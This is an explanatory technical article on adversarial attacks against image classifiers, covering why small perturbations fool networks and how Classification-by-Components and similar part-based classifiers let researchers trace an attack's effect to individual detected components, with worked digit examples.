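# Explaining adversarial attacks on image classifiers through component-level reasoning

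## Adversarial perturbations and classifiers that decide from parts

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label, or class, from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "fire truck". Most are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, are learned from labelled examples. These networks are accurate, but a small, deliberate change to an image, often too slight for anyone to notice, can make them return a wrong label with high confidence. Researchers have known this for more than a decade. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still find no consensus on why it happens and no strong general defence.

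It is hard to describe what went wrong inside an ordinary network because the thousands of numbers it computes between the pixels and the label have no names. Some classifiers are easier to read because they first detect parts or attributes in the image (a vertical stroke, a red border, a striped coat) and then weigh these as evidence for and against each class. After an attack on such a classifier, one can compare the parts detected before and after and look for the difference that changed the decision, though whether this explains the attack depends on what one wants explained.

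### How small is small

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, intended to make the classifier give a wrong answer on x + δ. The attacker must keep the size of δ, by a chosen measure, at or below a limit ε. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each grey pixel or three for each coloured one, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

The size of a perturbation is commonly measured by its L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. If an attacker shifts all of them by 0.1, the L∞ size is 0.1 and the L2 size is √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8. If the attacker changes only one pixel, by 0.9, both sizes are 0.9. The single-pixel change is therefore nine times as large as the other under L∞ but only about a third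 as large under L2. A classifier can thus resist changes that are small by one measure and fail badly on changes that are small by the other.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common limit is an L∞ size of 8/255 (about 0.031), which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Adversarial accuracy, also called "robust accuracy", is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack within the limit. Nobody can try every allowed perturbation, so a measured accuracy is only an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, and a better attack may lower it. One standard network in their study classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 0% under attack.

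### Four ways to find a perturbation

Three of the four attacks most relevant here need the gradient. For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the classifier's error, or loss, would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. Computing it requires the model's parameters, so these are white-box attacks.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, δ = ε · sign(gradient), which moves every pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. Tiny changes to each pixel can have a large effect because they add up. If a class score were a weighted sum of 784 pixels with an average absolute weight of 0.05, a step of 0.1 per pixel would shift the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or almost 4. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a popular way to explain a prediction is to show which pixels have the largest gradient, and that the same gradient,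 reversed, is the most effective local direction for destroying the prediction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size, recomputing the gradient each time. Whenever the total change exceeds ε, the attack moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit and uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that works. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2024) describes it as minimising ‖δ‖ + β · h(x + δ), where h is zero or negative exactly when the classifier returns the class the attacker wants, and β sets how much weight that success gets relative to the perturbation's size.

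The boundary attack needs only the label the classifier returns, not gradients or access to the parameters. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label remains wrong. This produces an image very close to the original, just on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary.

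An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. Perturbations also tend to transfer, meaning that one that fools a network often fools another that someone else trained separately. Any theory of why attacks succeed has to explain this.

### Recognition from parts

In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed recognition-by-components, a theory that people recognise objects by splitting them into simple volumes such as blocks, cylinders and cones. He called these volumes geons, put their number at 36 or fewer, and argued that an arrangement of two or three is often enough to identify an object quickly, even when something partly hides it. *Classification-by-Components* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) loosely models a neural network on this theory. The network learns its own components from training images instead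 of using geons.

Their design has three stages, and the other part-based classifiers discussed in later sections share them in some form:

1. A feature extractor, which is an ordinary neural network, turns the pixels into a list of internal numbers. The space of all such lists is the latent space.
2. A detection stage compares those numbers with each stored component and gives a detection probability d_k(x) between 0 and 1 for component k.
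3. A reasoning head combines the detection probabilities into a score for each class.

A component may be a learned image patch, a prototype that stands for a stored example, or an attribute with a human-given name and its own labelled training data. The heads also vary. In the one that Saralajew and colleagues built, a component can count for a class by its presence (positive reasoning), count for it by its absence (negative reasoning), or not matter (indefinite reasoning). In their example, the digit 1, a vertical bar counts for the class, curved strokes count against it, and the serif and base line are optional because only some people write them.

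A classifier that decides from parts is readable only after its feature extractor, which is the same kind of opaque network that other classifiers use. A perturbation to the pixels passes through this network and changes the detection probabilities that the classification head receives. The head may be simple enough to check by hand, but its design does not make those probabilities reliable.

### Patterns that predict the class and break easily

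Early explanations mostly attributed adversarial examples to high-dimensional geometry or to quirks in a finite training set. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that the perturbations exploit real regularities in the data. On this account, photographs of cats share faint patterns that predict "cat" in new photographs, but people cannot see these patterns, and a tiny change can erase or reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over those patterns, so the network uses both.

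Ilyas and colleagues define features for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that E[y · f(x)] is above zero. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for every image. Suppose one feature has an average agreement of 0.8 and an attack can lower it by 0.3, while another has 0.4 and an attack can lower it by 1.0. Both are useful on clean images, but under attack the first falls to 0.5 and the second to −0.6, so only the first is robustly useful. They call features like the second non-robust.

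The main experiment tests whether perturbations carry information about the class. The researchers took a training image, such as a dog, and picked another class, such as cat. They added a small perturbation that made a standard network classify the image as a cat, and stored it under the label "cat". They did this for the whole training set, which to a person now looks mislabelled throughout. Then they trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. If the perturbations were noise peculiar to the first network, the new one should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 63.3% when the researchers picked the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a cat. Training on the original data gave 95.3%.

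The lower figure is the better evidence. Under the fixed rule, the visible dog shape consistently predicts "cat" during training, so learning from visible shapes lowers a network's test score, yet the network still scored far above chance.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked images. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these rebuilt images had some resistance to attack, which suggests that the training data is part of the cause of vulnerability.

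They concluded that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, nobody should expect explanations of it that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. In a part-based classifier, for example, much of the output of a detector labeled "striped coat" may come from patterns that no person would call stripes.

### What later work supports and disputes

The relabelling result has held up. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. Researchers still dispute how much of adversarial vulnerability the result explains. Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes, and cited Preetum Nakkiran, who had built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing that generalised.

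Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning flaws in one trained network that don't reflect any pattern in the data. To find them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how far the perturbation moved the copies' outputs, on a scale where 1 is the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. Among successful PGD attacks on a standard network, 64.3% scored below 0.10 with a perturbation limit of 1/255, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. The non-robust features account therefore looks strong at 8/255, the usual benchmark limit, but weak for the smallest perturbations. Attacks that search for the smallest possible change, such as Carlini-Wagner and the boundary attack, might find more bugs than PGD does, but Crawford and colleagues measured the share of bugs only for PGD.

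The companion experiment has held up less well. In the same replication, ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 42.2% adversarial accuracy at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, took a gap of this kind as a sign that robust features alone may not be enough for a robust model. They also found that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, and concluded that these features are closer to shortcuts of supervised training than to real properties of the images. Crawford and colleagues instead thought the gap arose because the network trained on the rebuilt images had gone back to using non-robust features.

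Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are linked to patterns people recognise. If so, a perturbation that raises the output of a "stripes" detector may be related to actual stripes, which gives some hope of explaining such attacks.

Researchers have more recently looked for the cause in how networks store information. A network often represents more features than its latent space has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An attacker can exploit this overlap by changing many features at once. If fifty unrelated features each overlap with the target by 0.1, nudging each of them by 0.1 moves the target by 0.5. In *Adversarial Examples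 Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed in toy models that more superposition means more vulnerability and that adversarial training reduces superposition. Their explanation is also compatible with the relabelling experiment, since perturbations that work through combinations of useful features would still teach a new network something. In real networks, however, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it.

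Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks themselves. In a small linear model, the perturbations that PGD found lined up almost exactly with those they had calculated from the overlaps (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect alignment). Once the model had enough dimensions to keep all classes at right angles, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. When they compressed ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89, but the classifier's clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition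 is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Salvatore and colleagues criticise the feature account on geometric grounds. They studied the set of all possible images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. The set for "cat" therefore passes close to every picture of a dog. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, and Salvatore and colleagues argue that reliance on particular fragile features would not explain why the entire set shrinks. However, their causal argument relies on a simplified model, and the comparison between networks is a correlation.

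Fragile patterns can also mislead a classifier when there is no attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard network misclassified 4.28% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, that an adversarially trained network classified correctly. Removing fine detail from those images restored the correct answer in up to 31.8% of cases. This doesn't show that fine detail caused all the errors, and any two classifiers will disagree on some images. When the researchers transferred the fine detail to other images, it produced the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. A pattern that misleads a network in one image usually has no effect in another, so a catalogue of harmful patterns may be of limited use in explaining attacks.

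### Three things "why did the attack succeed?" can mean

Adversarial perturbations raise three questions for a part-based classifier, and the cases in later sections differ mainly in which of these they address.

- The evidence question: which detected components changed, and which of those changes altered the decision?
- The detector question: why did the detectors respond to a perturbation that people would ignore?
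- The repair question: what change to the model would have prevented the error?

Suppose a hypothetical classifier separates 1s from 7s using two components, an upright stroke and a top bar. The score for 7 is the average of the two detection probabilities. The score for 1 is the average of the stroke's probability and one minus the bar's. On a clean 1, the stroke is at 0.9 and the bar at 0.2, so 1 wins by 0.85 to 0.55. After an attack, the stroke is at 0.8 and the bar at 0.7, so 7 wins by 0.75 to 0.55. Restoring only the bar to 0.2 changes the prediction back to 1, while restoring only the stroke to 0.9 leaves it at 7. The change in the bar's probability therefore caused the error, and anyone can verify this exactly because the classifier's head is a short formula.

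Component-level reasoning does not explain why the bar detector's output rose from 0.2 to 0.7 when no person can see a bar. The cause lies in the feature extractor, and the theories above suggest three possibilities: a faint pattern that accompanies top bars in the training data, a blind spot specific to this network, or overlap with unrelated features. Experiments can distinguish some of these. For example, if the same perturbation also raises the bar detector's output in a copy trained from a different random start, the cause is unlikely to be a blind spot specific to one network.

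Showing that a repair works requires changing the model and then either attacking it again, preferably with an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the change), or proving that no perturbation below a given size can succeed (certified robustness). Knowing that the bar changed the decision does not show that a stricter bar detector would have helped, since a new attack aimed at the stricter detector might still push its score above 0.5, the point at which this classifier switches from 1 to 7. Repairs can also work without an explanation. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training, which did not require identifying any parts, raised adversarial accuracy at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%.

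## How a Classification-by-Components network turns detected parts into a class

The classifier of 1s and 7s described above had two components and fixed rules for combining them. A Classification-by-Components network (CBC) learns its components and rules from labelled images. Its rules are a few probabilities for each class. When a perturbation changes the answer, the formula that combines these probabilities shows how much each component contributed to the change, with some exceptions.

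### From pixels to detection probabilities

In the simplest version, each component is an image of the same size as the input, and training adjusts its pixels. The network passes the input x and every component κ_k through the same feature extractor f and compares the results. The detection probability is

d_k(x) = d(f(x), f(κ_k)),

where d is any similarity measure that lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when the two lists of numbers are identical. In 2019 Saralajew and colleagues used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists, and replaced negative values with zero. A detection probability of 1 therefore means that the image and the component point in the same direction in latent space. They may still look different to a person.

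Components can also be patches smaller than the input. The network then slides each patch across the image and computes a detection probability at every position. It can keep only the highest probability for each component (max pooling), or score each position separately and average the results, weighted by how much each position matters for a class.

### Three probabilities for each class and component

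For every pairing of a class with a component k, training sets one probability for each kind of reasoning: r⁺_k for positive (the component must be present), r⁻_k for negative (it must be absent) and r⁰_k for indefinite (it does not matter). The three always sum to 1. A component agrees with the class if it is required and detected, or if it must be absent and the network does not detect it. The score for class c is the total agreement divided by the total importance:

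p_c(x) = Σ_k [r⁺_k · d_k(x) + r⁻_k · (1 − d_k(x))] / Σ_k [r⁺_k + r⁻_k].

Suppose we draw components at random, all equally likely, and put each one back until we draw one that matters for the class. The score p_c(x) is the probability that this component agrees with the image, and 1 − p_c(x) is the probability that it disagrees, which is evidence against the class. Each class has a separate draw, so the scores of different classes need not sum to 1. An image can fit two classes perfectly, or fit none.

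Training minimises a margin loss. If y is the correct class and c is the wrong class with the highest score, the loss for an image is

max(0, p_c(x) − p_y(x) + γ).

The loss reaches zero once the correct class leads by γ, which Saralajew and colleagues set to 0.3 for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Leads of 0.3 and 0.8 therefore both give zero loss. This matters for attacks because an attacker has to remove the lead to change the predicted class.

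### A 4, a 9 and the top stroke

A toy network with three components and two classes, each a digit, simplifies what one of the 2019 networks learned about those digits.

| Component | Class 4 | Class 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Left corner | must be present (r⁺ = 1) | must be present (r⁺ = 1) |
| Top stroke | must be absent (r⁻ = 1) | must be present (r⁺ = 1) |
| Bottom curve | does not matter (r⁰ = 1) | does not matter (r⁰ = 1) |

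Two components matter for each class, so the total importance is 2 in both cases. The formula becomes

p_4 = (corner + 1 − top) / 2 and p_9 = (corner + top) / 2.

On a clean 4, the detection probability is 1 for the corner and 0 for the top stroke. Class 4 scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1.0 and class 9 scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The detection probability of the bottom curve does not affect either score.

Now suppose a perturbation raises the top-stroke detection to 0.6 and leaves the corner detection unchanged. The score for 4 drops to (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, the score for 9 rises to (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, and the network classifies the image as a 9. The label flips when the top-stroke detection passes 0.5. Each increase of 0.1 in that detection lowers the score for 4 by 0.05 and raises the score for 9 by the same amount, because the stroke is evidence against 4 and for 9. The attacker can change the label while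 the image still scores well as a 4, since that score is 0.75 when the label flips.

The corner cannot change which of these two classes scores higher, because both scores would drop by 0.5 if its detection probability fell to zero. That drop would matter only if a third class were close behind.

### Full confidence from almost no evidence

In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) pointed out a flaw in the original formula, which came from their own earlier design. If every r⁺ and r⁻ for class 4 in the toy network is multiplied by 0.01, the corner has r⁺ = 0.01 and r⁰ = 0.99. According to these probabilities, the corner almost certainly does not matter, and neither does the top stroke. Yet the score on a clean 4 is (0.01 + 0.01)/0.02, which is still 1, because the factor of 0.01 cancels between the numerator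 and denominator. A network can therefore be fully confident in a class when its probabilities amount to almost no evidence.

Because of this flaw, someone who reads the table of learned probabilities may conclude that a component is irrelevant when it decides the class. The flaw also means that many different settings give the same perfect score, and Saralajew and colleagues think this is why training often settles on a poor one. They tested small networks with 20 components and no feature extractor on MNIST. One network using the original formula learned several identical zeros and no component specific to 4, 5, 8 or 9. Its probabilities for those four digits were almost the same, so it was more or less guessing among them, and its accuracy was around 70%.

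A revised formula raised the accuracy of such networks from 70.0% to 77.6% with one measure of the distance between images, and from 81.8% to 87.4% with another. With a third measure, which tolerates small distortions such as slight rotations, both formulas reached 92.5%. So the revision helped most with the cruder measures. Because the tests replaced the whole formula at once, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from removing the scaling flaw.

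The flaw can make the raw probabilities misleading, but it does not affect a comparison of evidence before and after an attack. The evidence maps that Saralajew and colleagues drew in 2019 use the probabilities divided by the total importance, and rescaling the original probabilities does not change these values.

### The revised formula

The revised network drops indefinite reasoning and gives each class its own set of component weights:

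p_c(x) = Σ_k b_k · [r_k · d_k(x) + (1 − r_k) · (1 − d_k(x))].

Here b_k is the weight of component k for class c, and r_k is the probability that the component must be present rather than absent. The weights of a class sum to 1, and a component that does not matter has a weight of 0. In the toy network the weights are ½, ½ and 0 for both classes, and the scores are the same as before.

The weights cannot all shrink together, since lowering one means raising another. A score of 1 is also harder to reach, because every component with nonzero weight must have an r_k of exactly 0 or 1 and a detection probability that matches it. If r_k is ½ for every component, the score is ½ for every image, however clear the detections are. Uncertain rules now produce an uncertain score, which the original formula did not guarantee.

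### Dividing a lost margin among the components

Multiplying out the brackets turns the score into a weighted sum of detections plus a constant:

p_c(x) = u_c + Σ_k w_c,k · d_k(x), where w_c,k = b_k · (2r_k − 1) and u_c = Σ_k b_k · (1 − r_k).

The value w_c,k is positive for a component that must be present and negative for one that must be absent. The original formula can also be written this way, with w_c,k equal to (r⁺_k − r⁻_k) divided by the total importance.

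Let y be the correct class and c the class that wins after the attack. The margin is p_y − p_c. Subtracting the margin after the attack from the margin before it removes the constants and leaves

lost margin = Σ_k (w_y,k − w_c,k) · (d_k(x) − d_k(x + δ)).

Each term belongs to one component, and the terms add up to the whole loss in margin. In the toy example, the margin fell from 0.5 to −0.1, a loss of 0.6. The top stroke's term is (−0.5 − 0.5) · (0 − 0.6) = 0.6, so it accounts for all of the loss.

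Suppose instead that the weights are unequal, so that the 4 has a weight of 0.6 on the corner and 0.4 on the top stroke, and the 9 has the reverse. An attack halves the corner's detection score and raises the top stroke's to 0.55.

| Component | Before | After | w_4 − w_9 | Lost margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left corner | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Top stroke | 0.0 | 0.55 | −1.0 | 0.55 |

The margin falls by 0.65, from 0.60 to −0.05, and the change in the top stroke's detection accounts for about 85% of the fall. But the change in the corner's detection was also necessary, because restoring the corner alone raises the margin to 0.05 and makes the answer 4 again. A component with a small share of the fall can therefore still be necessary for the attack to succeed. Finding out which changes the attack depended on requires restoring detections one at a time, as with the 1 and the 7.

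The same subtraction works for any classifier whose last step is a weighted sum, including most ordinary networks. A CBC differs in that the items in its sum are meant to be recognisable parts and its weights have a fixed scale.

### Where the accounting breaks down

The subtraction assumes that the same weights apply before and after the attack, which is not always true. Because people write some digits in more than one way, both the 2019 networks with patch components and the small revised networks have two sets of reasoning probabilities for each class. The class score is the higher of the two results. One revised network learned a set for the American 7, which needs an upper right corner and no circles, and another for the European 7, which has a bar across the middle.

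If the attack changes which set scores highest, the shares are no longer unique. Suppose one set for the 9 depends only on the top stroke and the other only on a closed loop. Before the attack, the stroke is at 0.3 and the loop at 0.2, so the 9 scores 0.3. After it, they are at 0.4 and 0.7, so the 9 scores 0.7. With the stroke set's weights, the stroke accounts for 0.1 of the rise and the switch between sets for 0.3. With the loop set's weights, the loop accounts for 0.5 and the switch for −0.1. Both versions add up to 0.4, and there is no principled reason to prefer either. Restoring one detection at a time still works. Returning the loop to 0.2 lowers the score to 0.4, while returning the stroke to 0.3 leaves it at 0.7.

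With max pooling, the head receives only a component's highest detection value, and after an attack that value may come from a different place in the image. For example, a "hooked beak" component might score 0.4 on the beak in a clean photograph and 0.7 on a patch of background in the attacked one. The component's share would still be arithmetically correct, but it would be wrong to report that the beak now looks more hooked. The explanation therefore has to give the position and value of each detection before and after the attack.

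### When a less similar part decides

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) describes a part-based classifier with a simpler head. Its feature extractor divides the image into a grid, and the prototypes' detection values sum to 1 at each position. For each class, the network multiplies each prototype's highest value across the grid by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have no upper limit but cannot be negative, so a prototype can never count against a class. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the network was 84.3% accurate and typically used only about four prototypes to support an answer. The prototypes were also fairly consistent, since on average 93% of the test patches that best matched a prototype showed the same part of the bird.

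The weights cause the problem because they can let a prototype that resembles the image less outscore one that resembles it more. When Saralajew and colleagues examined a PIP-Net trained on CUB, the average weight was 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. If single prototypes had those weights, a blue jay prototype detected at 0.62 would outscore a green jay prototype detected at a full 1.0.

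In one photograph, PIP-Net mistook a fish crow for a common raven. The most similar component was a feather pattern that correctly indicated a fish crow. A hooked beak, typical of ravens, was less similar to anything in the picture, but its weight was high enough to decide the classification. Nobody had attacked this photograph, but an attacker could exploit the same imbalance, because a small increase in a heavily weighted detection changes the score a lot. Someone who looked only at the list of best-matching parts would also miss the cause of the error.

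Making the weights of each class sum to 1 removes the difference in scale between classes, but the most similar part still may not decide the result, because a class can put most of its weight on one component. When Saralajew and colleagues ran their revised network on a fish crow, the largest contribution to either the crow or the raven score came from a component that counted towards the raven, and they could not interpret that component. The network still correctly identified the crow, which they credit to the many other components that also counted. They call the deep version of their network only partially interpretable, partly because they often could not tell whether a component had responded to the bird or to the background.

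That deep version reuses PIP-Net's feature extractor, which further limits the margin accounting. The prototypes' detection values at one position sum to 1, so when one rises, others must fall. The shares of the lost margin still add up, but they no longer describe separate changes. Restoring one detection without changing the rest may give a combination that no image could produce.

### Evidence from absent parts

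Without negative reasoning, the toy network cannot tell a 4 from a clean 9. If the missing top stroke no longer counts as evidence for a 4, the only requirement left is the corner. A clean 9 has both the corner and the stroke, so the 4 and the 9 both score 1.0. Saralajew and colleagues make the same point with two species that share N features, where one species has an additional feature. With positive reasoning alone, N + 1 features can support one species and only N the other, but if absence also counts, both have N + 1.

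The toy example also suggests that negative reasoning has a drawback. With positive reasoning only, raising the top stroke to 0.6 on a clean 4 leaves the 4 ahead by 1.0 to 0.8. Negative reasoning makes the stroke count twice. Trained networks with negative reasoning aren't necessarily easier to fool, though. In tests on MNIST, the revised network did better under attack than a version restricted to positive reasoning.

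Trained networks use the absence of components as evidence when needed. In 2019 Saralajew and colleagues gave a network nine components for the ten digits. It learned one for each digit except the 1, which it recognised mostly by the absence of anything resembling an 8, and its accuracy was still about 99.3%. On ImageNet they used 5,000 components. An average class had a positive reasoning probability above 0.75 for about 5 of them and a negative one above 0.75 for about 2,782, so strongly required parts made up only about 0.2% of its strong evidence. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the network uses absences to narrow down the classes and present parts to refine the choice. An attack on such a network may be hard to explain, because the lost margin could consist of thousands of small contributions from parts that should have been missing, and no short list of components would cover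 it. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the network's five best guesses for only 82.4% of images, about the level of a 2012 network.

The most striking figures on negative reasoning come from the revised network. Saralajew and colleagues compared three heads on the same type of feature extractor, using the datasets CUB, CARS (196 car models) and PETS (37 cat and dog breeds).

| Classification head | CUB | CARS | PETS |
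|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net: positive reasoning, no upper limit on weights | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Revised CBC: positive and negative reasoning | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Revised CBC: positive reasoning only | 28.6% | 25.3% | 69.5% |

Saralajew and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to negative reasoning. The drop from 87.8% to 28.6% is large, but PIP-Net also lacks negative reasoning and reaches 84.3%. The failure comes from combining positive reasoning with weights that must sum to 1. With a different feature extractor and 2,000 components, the revised network rarely used negative reasoning and still reached 83.3% on CUB, slightly above PIP-Net's 82.0% with the same type of extractor. Saralajew and colleagues considered this version's predictions less reliable. The evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs, that a head with limited weights needs either negative reasoning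 or some substitute for it, such as a large stock of components.

Researchers use the term "negative reasoning" in different ways. In ProtoPNet, an earlier part-based classifier, it means that a detected prototype lowers a class's score through a negative weight. In a CBC, it means that an undetected component raises the score. The difference is unimportant for explaining an attack. A component that must be absent, with weight b, adds b · (1 − d) = b − b · d to the score, and the constant b cancels when one subtracts the scores before and after the attack. The constant does affect the score itself, so a class can score well simply because the image resembles nothing else. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) describes this risk in NP-ProtoPNet, a variant that also counts the absence of other classes' prototypes.

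Ordinary networks also rely on absences, though nobody designed them to. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet classifiers in *What is Missing?*. For each unit near the end of a network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In one network, VGG19, average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. It fell to 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the unit least, so the units were evidently responding in part to the absence of whatever those patches showed. In several examples, features of one dog breed suppressed a unit that supported a similar breed, much as happens in the toy network with a 4 and a 9.

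Standard explanation methods highlight parts of the image, so they tend to miss evidence from absent parts, which have no pixels to highlight. Hesse and colleagues address this by computing the explanation for a class on images of other classes, where the missing part is visible. They note that a targeted FGSM attack involves the same calculation, since it takes the gradient for a class that the image does not belong to. A CBC does not need this extra step because it lists its negative components explicitly.

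A feature's absence can be poor evidence for a class, even when the network's use of it is explicit. In one case, the revised CBC counted the lack of water in the background as evidence that a bird was a cardinal. Hesse and colleagues show that such evidence can cause serious errors. They trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured sticker beside it, then used a standard method to stop the network from relying on the sticker's presence. The network still treated the sticker's absence as a sign of cancer. When they added stickers to photographs of malignant lesions, it classified only 17% of them correctly. Penalising reliance on the absence as well raised this to 43%.

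## A handwritten 4 misread as a 9

The toy network for 4s and 9s simplifies a real experiment. In 2019 Saralajew and colleagues trained two small CBCs on MNIST, attacked each with an altered image of a 4, and searched the reasoning heads for what had changed the answer. They concluded that a CBC can show what causes an adversarial error. Saralajew repeated the claim in his 2020 doctoral dissertation, *New Prototype Concepts in Classification Learning*. The experiment answers the evidence question for two images, but not the detector question. The main paper also does not check the answer to the evidence question by changing any detection back.

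### Two networks with one difference

Both networks have eight components, each a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, and a feature extractor with only two layers. The researchers chose eight components hoping to get the four quarters of a circle and four straight lines, and the learned patches resembled strokes, arcs and line endings.

Each network compares every patch with the image at 22 by 22 positions. Max pooling over blocks of 3 by 3 shrinks the result to a detection map of 7 by 7, so the head receives 49 × 8 = 392 detection probabilities. Every class has separate reasoning probabilities at each position, which means that it can require a stroke in one place and rule it out in another. The class score is a weighted average over the positions,

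p_c(x) = Σ_i α_c,i · p_c,i(x),

where p_c,i(x) is the original CBC formula applied at position i, and the weights α_c,i of a class sum to 1.

The networks differ only in these weights. In the learned-weight network, training sets each position's weight for each class, while the equal-weight network gives every position a fixed weight of 1/49. Both classified about 97.3% of test digits correctly. The boundary attack was then used to make an adversarial image for each network.

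### Four kinds of evidence

At each position, a component can support a class in two ways and contradict it in two ways. In the table, r̄⁺ and r̄⁻ are the positive and negative reasoning probabilities, each divided by the total importance, and d is the detection probability.

| | Component detected | Component not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Class requires its presence | evidence for: r̄⁺ · d | evidence against: r̄⁺ · (1 − d) |
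| Class requires its absence | evidence against: r̄⁻ · d | evidence for: r̄⁻ · (1 − d) |

The four quantities, summed over the eight components, add up to exactly 1 at each position, so they account for all the evidence. Saralajew and colleagues drew each quantity as a separate picture, either a heatmap or a reconstruction. The heatmap adds up the components at each position and colours the total from blue to red. The reconstruction pastes the patches onto a black image, each scaled by its share of the evidence. The researchers could overlay the position weights on either picture to highlight the regions that matter for the decision.

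They also made pictures without an input image, by setting every detection to its ideal value for a class. Each picture shows what the network has learned about that class. Comparing it with the pictures for a clean image and an attacked one shows where the attack created a mismatch.

The paper shows heatmaps for the learned-weight network and reconstructions for the equal-weight one, because the researchers judged each more meaningful for that network. This makes the two networks harder to compare. A heatmap shows where a component responded but not which one. A reconstruction shows a shape, but its brightness is hard to read as an amount because the researchers normalised it.

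### A few pixels in the top bar

The learned-weight network has a short description of a 4: a corner on the left, no stroke at the top and no stroke at the bottom. Its description of a 9 is similar but requires a top stroke. The clean image matched the description of a 4 perfectly and scored 1.

The attack brightened a small patch of pixels where a 9 has its top bar. According to Saralajew and colleagues, this changed the detection map at a single position. As in the toy network, the new detection counted against the 4 and for the 9, and the image now fitted both classes.

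If the three checks have equal weight, the two scores are again equal when the top-stroke detection reaches 0.5, where both are 0.83. Changing the weight on the top stroke would change the 0.83 but not the 0.5, as long as both classes used the same weights. When two descriptions differ in only one component, reweighting that component does not make the attack harder.

The tie is partly a product of the attack, because the boundary attack makes images that lie just past the decision boundary, where the two leading scores are almost equal in any network. The informative result is that both classes still fitted well when they tied, because their descriptions have so much in common.

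The claim that only one position changed probably needs qualifying. After pooling, each position depends on a 9 by 9 pixel block, and neighbouring blocks overlap, so a bright patch would normally fall into several of them. Other detections may therefore have shifted too, either slightly or at positions where the weights are low.

### Noise across the background

The equal-weight network learned whole digits. Its reconstructions look like real 4s and 9s, with some extra checks that certain parts are absent, such as a top stroke on a 4. The clean 4 scored only about 0.8 because a perfect score requires agreement at all 49 positions.

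Completely reversing the evidence at one position changes one class's lead over another by at most 2/49, or about 0.04, so no single position can decide the answer here. If the 4 leads by 0.3, an attacker has to affect at least eight positions to overcome that lead.

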